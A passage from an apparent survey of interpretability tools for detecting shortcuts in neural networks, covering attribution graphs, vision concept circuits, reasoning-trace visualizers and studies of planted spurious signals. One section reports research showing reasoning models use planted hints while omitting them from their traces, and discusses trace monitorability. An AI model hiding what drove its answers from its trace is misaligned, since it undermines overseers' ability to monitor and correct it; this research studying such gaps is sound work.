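The largest omission is attention. The graphs show what information the heads move but not why they move it from one item and not another. In one case, features that mark the start of a new sentence seemed to help the model break off a harmful answer. When the researchers suppressed these features with attention fixed, the model refused more directly, but when they let the attention weights change, it continued with the harmful answer. The graph had missed the important effect because it acted through attention. For a question about a picture, a graph could miss how the model links the word "knife" to the right object.

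Even a readable graph may leave it unclear what the model is doing. Given a patient with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, and the graph included features for both. But the listed symptoms contributed only weak input to the features for acute coronary syndrome, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

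The researchers say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The examples show that a model can take intermediate steps, but not how often it does. The diagrams are also simplified by hand, and pruning similarly makes the graphs easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. A weak shortcut could be among the removed nodes.

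### Concept circuits in vision transformers

An attribution graph covers one input, but someone looking for shortcuts usually wants to know what a model does in general. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) adapted cross-layer transcoders to vision transformers and used the weights to build a "global concept circuit", a graph that doesn't depend on a particular image.

The basic weight between an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t* measures how strongly the output of *s* matches the input that *t* responds to. Two features that never occur in the same image can still have a large weight between them, as Ameisen and colleagues had found in language models. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the frequency with which both features are active:

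*ŵ*ₛₜ = P(*s* and *t* are both active) × *w*ₛₜ

They then search for spurious features in two steps:

1. For a class such as "freight car", the program finds the "target" feature with the most influence on the score for that class.
2. It takes images of the class from three datasets and counts how often each earlier feature is active together with the target. It flags features that are rarely active with the target but have a high weight to it.

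| Weight to the target | Rarely active with the target | Often active with the target |
|---|---|---|
| High | "spurious" | "causal" |
| Low | no label | "non-discriminative" |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the program flagged graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. It needs no labels for such cues, but a person still has to look at the images that activate a feature and identify what they share.

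Both cues matched spurious features that earlier researchers had reported, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing them by adding graffiti to pictures of other vehicles or removing feeders from pictures of hummingbirds. Two classes are also too few to estimate how often the program is right.

The labels "spurious" and "causal" are questionable too. A rare feature can be relevant, such as a part of a bird that is visible in only a few photographs. A spurious feature that appears in most images of a class would be labeled "causal". Most of ImageNet's sea turtles are on beaches, so the program could well label sand "causal". Using three datasets helps only if they don't share a bias.

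Chen and colleagues tested whether the weights identify concepts that matter to the model. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they replaced the activations of ten features with their averages and measured accuracy. They chose the ten features at random, by *ŵ*, by the basic weight alone, or by joint activity alone.

| Features replaced | Accuracy of CLIP (%) | Accuracy of DINO (%) | Accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet labels (%) |
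|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Ten at random | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Ten with the most joint activity | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| Ten with the highest basic weight | 48 | 67 | 60 |
| Ten with the highest *ŵ* | 22 | 62 | 44 |

Replacing the features with the highest *ŵ* did the most damage in all three models, so the combined weight indicates importance better than either of its parts. But this test does not distinguish relevant features from spurious ones, since both can be important.

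A separate experiment used graphs for individual images to correct a classifier based on CLIP. The researchers built one circuit from Waterbirds images with land backgrounds and another from images with water backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits represent the bird and features in only one represent the background, and they replaced the presumed background features with their averages. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 60% and 97%, respectively.

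The table for this experiment has no results for birds on water. A classifier that only became more likely to predict "waterbird" would also do better on waterbirds on land, and testing it on landbirds on water would reveal this. This is a realistic concern because replacing random features made the classifier more likely to predict "landbird", with 22% accuracy on waterbirds and 100% on landbirds.

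### Open tools and later work

Anthropic published the code for its display, and others have since built open tools for the whole procedure. One of these, circuit-tracer, computes the graphs and provides an interface for exploring and annotating them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used it on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph took from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the largest, with at most 7,500 features per graph. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. It cites a replication of circuit tracing on a simple known mechanism, and work that uses feature interactions to trace attention, which Anthropic's original graphs leave out.

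Because these graphs are so quick to compute, most of the work is in reading them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features and sort them into groups, and reports useful annotations. The study covers one model, with 15 reference graphs and a set of graphs about capitals. The grouping ignores which layer and token a feature belongs to and how features influence one another. It could therefore put two features with similar labels in the same group even if one is part of the two-step path and the other is part of a direct association.

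*DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to image generators and tests them on colour priors, which are a generator's preferences for certain colours. To correct a prior, the researchers changed features selected either from the graph or because they were often active together. Changing the features from the graph corrected the prior more often and destroyed the object less often. On a second type of generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing them still destroyed a third of the objects, so these features evidently represented more than colour.

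*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts both images and text. The program computes the graph, and human experts derive the final circuit from it. A builder could use such a graph to look for a "knife" feature among the image tokens, which would partly replace the list of detected objects in VisQA. Suppressing that feature would show whether the model's answer about the image depends on it. If no such feature appears, the model may have missed the knife, or the transcoder may never have learned a feature for knives.

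## Visualizing the written reasoning of language models

An attribution graph explains a model's choice of one token, but many language models now write a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens before they answer. In the trace, a model may restate the problem, recall facts, calculate, abandon an approach and check its results. It then generates the answer with the whole trace as part of its input, so the trace can change the answer. A builder can read a trace without access to the weights, and sometimes the fault is visible in the text, such as a wrong date or a skipped step in a calculation.

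*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided raw reasoning traces, while OpenAI and Google provided only summaries, which can omit a sentence that a builder needs.

Full traces are hard to check because they are long and rarely linear. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 144 sentences on each hard maths problem. Even an easy problem can produce a lot of text. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a trace for a problem that asks how many clips a woman sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. About 65% of the steps in that trace rechecked or refined the solution. When Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, several complained that traces lacked a summary,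 and four could not connect conclusions with their premises.

### Checking each step in ReasonDiag

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag to show which steps of a trace are wrong and which later steps depend on them. A program first analyses the trace:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and treats each one as a step.
2. A language model, GPT-5 in the published version, labels each step by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing uncertainty. It also sets aside steps that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
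3. For each remaining step, GPT-5 identifies the premises, which are the earlier steps that it relies on. The user's question counts as step 0.
4. A fact-checking tool called Loki searches the web for evidence that supports or refutes the step. If the sources conflict or Loki finds none, the program flags the step as a factual error and leaves the decision to the user.
5. GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into logical formulas, then into code for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once.

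The paper's example is the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace contains the step "The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992", followed by the subtraction 2025 − 1992. The date is a factual error, since the launch was in 1990. If *L* is the launch year and *N* the number of years, the premises are *L* = 1992 and *N* = 2025 − *L*, and the conclusion is *N* = 33. No values make both premises true and the conclusion false, so the logic is valid, although the correct answer is 35. A builder who knows this can look for the source of the wrong date without changing the arithmetic.

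To establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, the solver must search for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and find none. Showing that the premises and the conclusion can be true together is a much weaker test. "Hubble was launched in 1992" and "Hubble is 40 years old" can both be true if nothing in the formulas fixes the current year, but neither follows from the other. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues write only that their program checks satisfiability and that small leaps in logic fail the check, so it is unclear how strict their test is. If GPT-5 drops a condition when translating a sentence, the result may also be wrong for the original text, even though Z3 solves the formulas correctly.

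The user explores the result in two linked diagrams, next to the original text. The arc diagram gives an overview, with all the steps in order along a horizontal line. Red arcs above the line run forward from each faulty step to the later steps it affects. Grey arcs below the line run back from expressions of uncertainty to the earlier steps being reconsidered. The user can filter the steps by function or by importance, for example by how many steps depend on them.

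The node-link diagram shows the argument in more detail. GPT-5 groups the steps into nested sections with short summaries, and lines connect each step to its premises. A red circle marks a step the program flags as wrong. A green circle with a red outline marks a step that seems correct in itself but depends directly or indirectly on a faulty premise, like the subtraction in the Hubble example. Clicking on a faulty step shows the web evidence or the list of premises.

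To measure how accurately ReasonDiag detects errors, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues had ten people label the 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 traces. They compared ReasonDiag with two prompts that just ask GPT-5 to find the errors. In the table, precision is the share of flagged steps that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two. All figures are averages over the 13 traces.

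| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with the BIG-Bench prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 with the DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

At its average recall and precision, ReasonDiag would find eight errors in a trace containing ten and raise about 18 false alarms. The BIG-Bench prompt would find six or seven and raise about nine false alarms. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues prefer the higher recall because a user can dismiss a false alarm but would have to reread the whole trace to find a missed error. That is reasonable if false alarms are quick to dismiss. In one trace, though, precision was only about 5%, or roughly 19 false alarms for every real error flagged.

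About 44% of the false alarms arose because the program wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged steps that depended on it. In one trace, it flagged the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers, because the web search had found a similar claim that was not equivalent. This mistake led to a run of 18 flagged steps. A user can dismiss the whole run by following the red lines in the diagram back to that statement and checking it.

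Two case studies show how people used the diagrams. A mathematics student examined a 97-step trace of a calculation with unknown digits. She selected the final answer, which was outlined in red, and followed the red path back to the step that caused the error. The model had written that one had to borrow from the thousands digit, but it did not reduce that digit in the calculation. Elsewhere she noticed errors with only short outgoing arcs, each followed by expressions of uncertainty. There the model had gone back and tried to correct itself.

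The other user, a doctoral student in machine learning, looked at a DeepSeek-R1 trace about which New York Yankees player had the most walks in the 1977 season. He found that the trace introduced some statistics with phrases like "I'm not sure", and that later steps repeated them as established facts without new evidence. He also found a branch about another candidate, Roy White, that ended before the trace had compared him with the others. A reader of the plain text could have found both problems, but would have had to remember the wording of a much earlier sentence.

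Sixteen people, including these two, used ReasonDiag on the same two traces and rated it on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave it 6.25 for locating errors, 6.06 for diagnosing them and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The display of how errors spread scored lower, at 5.44, and some participants found its many crossing lines unreadable. The ratings are opinions and do not measure how many errors people found. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings do not support the paper's claim that the tool works better than reading.

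### Overviews of one trace and of many

Felder and colleagues compared their tool, ReTrace, with plain text. ReTrace shows how a model divided up its work, for example how much of the reasoning trace went into solving the problem and how much into checking the solution, but it does not look for errors. A language model sorts the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, refining and verifying it, and giving the final answer. It also divides the phases into smaller parts and summarizes each.

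ReTrace has two layouts. One fills the screen with a block for each phase, which expands when the user clicks it. The other is a timeline where the length of each phase is proportional to its number of steps. In both, the user can open a summary to read the original text.

Eighteen participants used both layouts and plain text, each with a different problem. The first four rows of the table give medians.

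| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of verification (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ease of the task (1–7, higher is easier) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found the step where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
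| Correctly judged whether the answer was right (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The biggest difference is in the estimates of the share of verification, but both layouts display that share, so participants only had to read it off. Compared with plain text, the lower workload with the blocks and the greater ease with the timeline were statistically significant, but participants were not significantly faster with either layout.

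Neither layout helped people judge whether the answer was right. The problems were so easy that 17 of the 18 participants judged this correctly with plain text, which left almost no room for improvement. The study therefore supports using ReTrace to understand a trace, but it can't show whether the tool helps people notice a wrong answer or a shortcut. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the trace accurately reflects the model's internal processing.

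A builder with thousands of traces needs a different kind of overview. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, map how a model's preference among the answers to multiple-choice questions changes as it writes. After each step of the trace, they measure the distance from the current state *s* to every possible answer *c*:

*d*(*s*,*c*) = *p*(*c*|*s*)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*(*c*|*s*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer at that point, and *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose four one-token answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their distances are 2, 4, 8 and 8. Dividing each distance by their sum gives 0.09, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.36, and these four numbers describe the state. The program puts the correct answer first for every question so it can combine traces from different questions. It then uses t-SNE to project the states onto a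 two-dimensional map, where darker areas contain more states.

Zhou and colleagues drew separate maps for correct and incorrect traces and for successive fifths of each trace. On 50 maths problems, the states of larger Llama models moved towards the correct answer faster than those of smaller ones. Incorrect traces usually approached a wrong answer early, sometimes within the first 20–40% of the steps, while correct traces mostly reached the right answer in the last fifth.

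Another of their measures seems to conflict with this result. It counts a state as consistent if its nearest answer is also the nearest one at the end of the trace. Incorrect traces were less consistent than correct ones, although one would expect traces that settle early to be more consistent. A possible explanation is that the map shows whether a state is near the correct answer more clearly than it shows which wrong answer the state is near. A trace could then move from one wrong answer to another and still appear to have settled.

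These features also partly predict which traces are correct. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features and used it to weight the votes when a model answers the same question many times. With up to 50 traces per question on the StrategyQA dataset, accuracy rose above 65%, compared with around 30% for unweighted voting. But StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, so the unweighted result is worse than guessing, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

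Traces that start near their final answer are the most interesting to someone looking for shortcuts. The model may have determined the answer before writing any argument for it, or the question may simply be easy. The map can't distinguish these cases. It also requires the probability of every answer, which closed models generally don't provide.

### Whether the trace reflects how the model got the answer

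A trace can pass every check in ReasonDiag and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes "The fruit is a banana. Its skin is yellow. The answer is yellow" about a picture of a yellow banana. Both observations are true and the conclusion follows, so all the circles would be green. But if the model would write the same thing about a green banana, its answer comes from the usual colour of bananas, even though the trace is valid for the first picture. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it explained its addition, but the attribution graph showed no sign of this.

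One way to test whether a trace is faithful is to plant a shortcut and see whether the trace mentions it. In April 2025, Anthropic published experiments that did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers put a correct or incorrect hint about the answer into the prompt. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned doing so.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study, gives average rates of 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds that the rates fell to 20% and 29% with potentially harmful prompts and were also lower on harder questions.

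A trace that doesn't mention a cue is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it. Reading many traces gives stronger evidence. If a model mentions a shortcut in 25% of the traces in which it uses it, and the mentions are independent, the chance that ten such traces contain no mention is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. But a model may almost never mention certain cues, and then reading more traces won't help. Another limit, according to the study's summary, is that the models could do these tasks without writing a trace. When a model can only solve a problem by writing out the steps, the trace may be more closely connected to the answer.

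Both models are now outdated, but later experiments have found similar gaps. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) then compared each trace with the visible answer text. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the answer text, so a builder who sees only the answer text would miss many of these admissions. The reverse almost never happened. Models tended to acknowledge hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but were less likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency or on information obtained unethically.

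*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) changes the trace instead of the prompt. The researchers insert a sentence that tells the model to leave out something the answer should include, such as Einstein. The sentence gives either a plausible reason or an extreme one, such as a hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted text affects the answer, but models do not disclose this. A trace can therefore influence an answer even when the model's later explanation is unreliable.

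Other researchers look inside the model. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gives three small open models hints and examines their activations before and after the trace, to detect when the reasoning is directed towards an answer that the hint suggested. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work on "reasoning theater", in which a model's answer is fixed early but its trace continues as if the answer were still undecided. This might appear as early convergence in the maps by Zhou and colleagues.

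*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that changed the model's answer. The experiments place a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before the question and include only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint may lead the model to reconsider B and find a good argument that it had overlooked. The trace may then correctly describe the argument that decided the answer and omit only what led the model to reconsider B. The paper also warns against searching traces for words from the hint, because a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

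The objection matters less when the purpose is to find shortcuts. A developer wants to know that the professor's opinion can change the answer, even if the argument that follows is sound. The hint experiments show this directly because they compare answers with and without the hint. But they work only for cues that the researchers planted and that the model uses. If a newer model ignores the hints, researchers have no cases in which to check its traces.

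*Lie to Me* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can follow what matters in a model's reasoning. A trace can be accurate in what it includes but omit a key factor, which makes the model hard to monitor. The study that introduced this distinction, cited in *Lie to Me*, found that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

### Resampling a trace from a chosen sentence

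The lines in ReasonDiag mean that GPT-5 judged one step to rely on another. To find out whether a step really affected what came after it, a builder has to change the step and let the model continue. *Thought Anchors* does this systematically. Suppose a trace consists of the sentences *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, and the builder wants to test *S*₁₃:

1. The model receives the question and the first 12 sentences. It writes a new 13th sentence and continues to an answer, 100 times.
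2. The program keeps only the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from *S*₁₃.
3. The model also continues 100 times from the original text, including *S*₁₃.
4. The program compares how often each answer occurs with and without the sentence.

If *p*(*a*) is the share of runs with answer *a* when the sentence is present, and *q*(*a*) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, then

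importance = Σₐ *q*(*a*) log (*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*))

Suppose 90% of the runs with the sentence give the answer 19 and 10% give 20. Without the sentence, 30% give 19 and 70% give 20. The importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03 with natural logarithms. If the sentence made no difference to the distribution of answers, the importance would be 0.

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate this with a trace about the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three. The share of resampled runs that ended in the right answer fell from the 6th to the 12th sentence, as the model continued along these lines. It rose sharply at the 13th sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal.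 The later calculation gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits.

A simpler test interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. This would miss the importance of the 13th sentence, because at that point the model has written a plan for the calculation but has not carried it out. Letting the model continue allows the plan to affect the answer.

The choice of test also changes which kinds of sentence appear to matter most. Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 traces from ten maths problems, one correct and one incorrect for each. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to go back, had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. This makes sense if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. But they chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time,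 where a change of plan is especially likely to change the answer. On easier problems, most sentences might have little effect.

The same runs can be used to measure the effect of one sentence on another. If a later conclusion appears in 80% of runs with an earlier sentence and in 30% of runs without it, the effect is 0.5. The project's website draws the trace as a graph, in which larger nodes are sentences with more influence and dashed lines connect sentences that affect each other. Unlike the lines in ReasonDiag, each line represents the result of an experiment on the model. Users can hover over a node to compare the alternative continuations.

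The experiments take a lot of computation. An average trace has 144 sentences, so 100 runs per sentence amount to 14,400 runs. If each run generates half of an average trace, or about 2,100 tokens, testing one trace takes about 30 million tokens. A builder could reduce this number by using ReasonDiag to choose a few steps and resampling only those.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation. They blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average, although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Blocking attention also gives the model an input unlike any from its training, which is the same problem as with pruning attention heads.

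A low importance score can be misleading because a model often returns to an idea after it is removed. If the proposal to convert to decimal reappears a few sentences later in most runs, removing it once will hardly change the answer, even though the model relies on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures a sentence's "resilience", the number of times its content must be removed before it stops reappearing. It also proposes a stricter measure of importance that compares the original with traces in which the content never appears.

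Resampling can also help with the hint experiments. Suppose a model follows the professor's hint and writes an argument for option B. The builder replaces the argument's central sentence and resamples the rest of the trace, keeping only runs in which that sentence's content never reappears. If 95 of 100 such runs still end in B, the argument was evidently not necessary for the answer. If the builder then deletes the hint from the prompt and only 20 of 100 new traces end in B, the answer depended on the hint, whatever the original trace said.

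## Do people find shortcuts with these tools?

In most of the successes described so far, the person using the tool had built it, had chosen the example or already knew the cue. For example, Delzer and Bender knew which groups they wanted SpRAy to find. The 16 people who rated ReasonDiag never did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. A fairer test gives the tool to people who don't know whether a model has a defect and compares their conclusions with the truth.

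Someone who uses these tools to look for shortcuts may face one of three tasks. In confirming, a builder suspects that an X-ray network uses a hospital tag in the images and wants to check. In discovering, the builder has no suspicion and has to notice the tag among everything else in the images. In clearing, the network is sound, and the builder has to recognise this instead of rejecting the network over a harmless oddity. A study that includes only defective networks doesn't test clearing, so a display that made every network look suspicious would seem excellent.

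*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that methods for correcting shortcuts typically leave out the discovery step and assume that the spurious attribute is already known.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which networks had been trained with one. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background. A network could then recognise that class without using the hand, the knee or the dog.

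To check whether a network had learned to rely on the signal, they calculated a "spurious score":

score(*c*, *j*) = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *x* is an image without the planted signal *c*, *x* + *c* is the same image with the signal added, *f* gives the class the network predicts, and *j* is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 400 clean hand X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 360 of these predictions to "pre-puberty". The network's score is then 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They did not compare networks in between, which use a cue only some of the time.

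The spurious score is the number of answers that change after an edit. A builder who already suspects the tag can calculate this score directly, which settles the first task better than any heatmap could. Heatmaps and similar tools are therefore most useful if they also work when nobody suspects a shortcut.

For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used three measures, all based on SSIM, a score of how similar two pictures look. As a rule of thumb, they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

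- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares a spurious network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the heatmaps that a spurious and a normal network produce for images without the signal. If they look alike, nothing in them would alert a user, so high values are bad.
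- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' heatmaps for images with the signal. High values are bad here too, because the normal network then looks as guilty as the spurious one. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for a spurious one.

The table shows the bone-age results, averaged over five networks of each kind. All four attribution methods start from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.

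| Method | K-SSD, tag | K-SSD, blur | CCM, tag | FAM, tag | FAM-GT, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When the signal was a tag, the heatmaps highlighted it fairly well in images that contained it. They were nearly useless for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

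The false alarms are just as worrying. Normal networks ignore the tag, but their heatmaps still moderately resembled the "tag only" ideal. With the plain gradient on dog breeds, the normal networks' heatmaps even matched the ideal slightly better (0.76) than the spurious networks' did (0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted on a dog photograph could not have told which kind of network had produced the heatmap.

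The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but three of the four values are below 0.4, so the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks looked different. A builder usually has only one network, however, and can't make this comparison. The measure also has no baseline, so two normal networks might differ from each other just as much.

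### Why clean images can hide the defect

Suppose a network has learned to answer "pre-puberty" whenever it detects the tag, and to judge the bones otherwise. On an X-ray without a tag, it judges the bones, and the heatmap may highlight them just as it would for a sound network. A builder could inspect a thousand X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use tags and find every heatmap reasonable. The builder also has to request the heatmap for "pre-puberty", because that is the class the tag counts as evidence for.

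The other two kinds of explanation in the study have the same limitation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, but the user has to define the concept by collecting example images. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the network depended on it, but TCAV failed for the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

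Influence functions, the third kind of explanation, rank the training images by how much each affected the network's error on a given test image. If that test image has a tag, more of the top-ranked training images will have one too, but the user has to choose such an image and notice what the results share. One common check of these rankings counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. The spurious networks scored better on this check, so a builder who relied on it would have gained confidence in a defective network.

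Adebayo and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

These measures compare pictures, and SSIM scores might overstate or understate what a person would notice. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but did not tell the other, "blinded" group. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions. The table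 gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, told | Normal model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No explanation led the blinded group to clearly reject the spurious model, since no median fell below the middle of the scale. Among participants who knew about possible signals, only those using TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unreliable for detecting an unknown signal and often fail even for a known one.

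The medians allow a slightly more favourable reading. Blinded participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same, so the explanations may have given them some reason for doubt. For TCAV users, the warning lowered both ratings by a point without widening the gap, so it may just have made them stricter. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle either point, but they do show why a study needs normal models. Influence functions lowered blinded participants' rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but the normal model's rating fell by the same amount. Without the normal model, that drop would have looked like success.

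### Information that people don't notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper with a nearly opposite title. They objected that SSIM values for heatmaps can't be compared with the statistics used for other kinds of explanation, and showed that the values can be misleading. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while ideal heatmaps, which highlighted exactly the right thing, scored 1.

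Their alternative replaces the human user with a second network, which sees one explanation at a time and has to decide whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. If this classifier is good enough, its average loss in bits is approximately

loss ≈ 1 − *D*(spurious explanations, normal explanations)

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all. In practice, the classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead and call it the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

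For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising the quirks of particular models. They ran the experiment on two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Dataset | Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
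|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites | Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square in the corner | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise over the whole image | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. The most surprising ones are for heatmaps of images that didn't contain the signal and didn't belong to the class that had it in training. On 3dshapes, the classifier still identified the spurious models from these heatmaps at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that a person could have used.

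The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a person would notice the defect, while Cardozo and colleagues ask whether the explanation contains any information about it. Both conclusions can be right, because a heatmap may contain a faint statistical trace of the defect that a classifier can learn to detect but a person can't see.

The classifier also relied on training data that a builder lacks, namely 140 labelled models, half of which had the same signal it would be tested on. The signal was "unknown" only in that nobody described it to the classifier. A builder with one finished network and no labelled examples can't train such a detector, and making the examples means training 200 models for each suspected signal. This is feasible for networks that sort simple shapes, but not for large ones.

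If the normal models were trained only on clean images, the classifier may have detected whether a model had been trained on images with stripes, rather than whether it relied on them to choose an answer. One could check this by training more models on images in which the stripe appears equally often in every class. The stripe would not help these models predict the class, so a good detector should label them normal.

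### Six experts with VisQA

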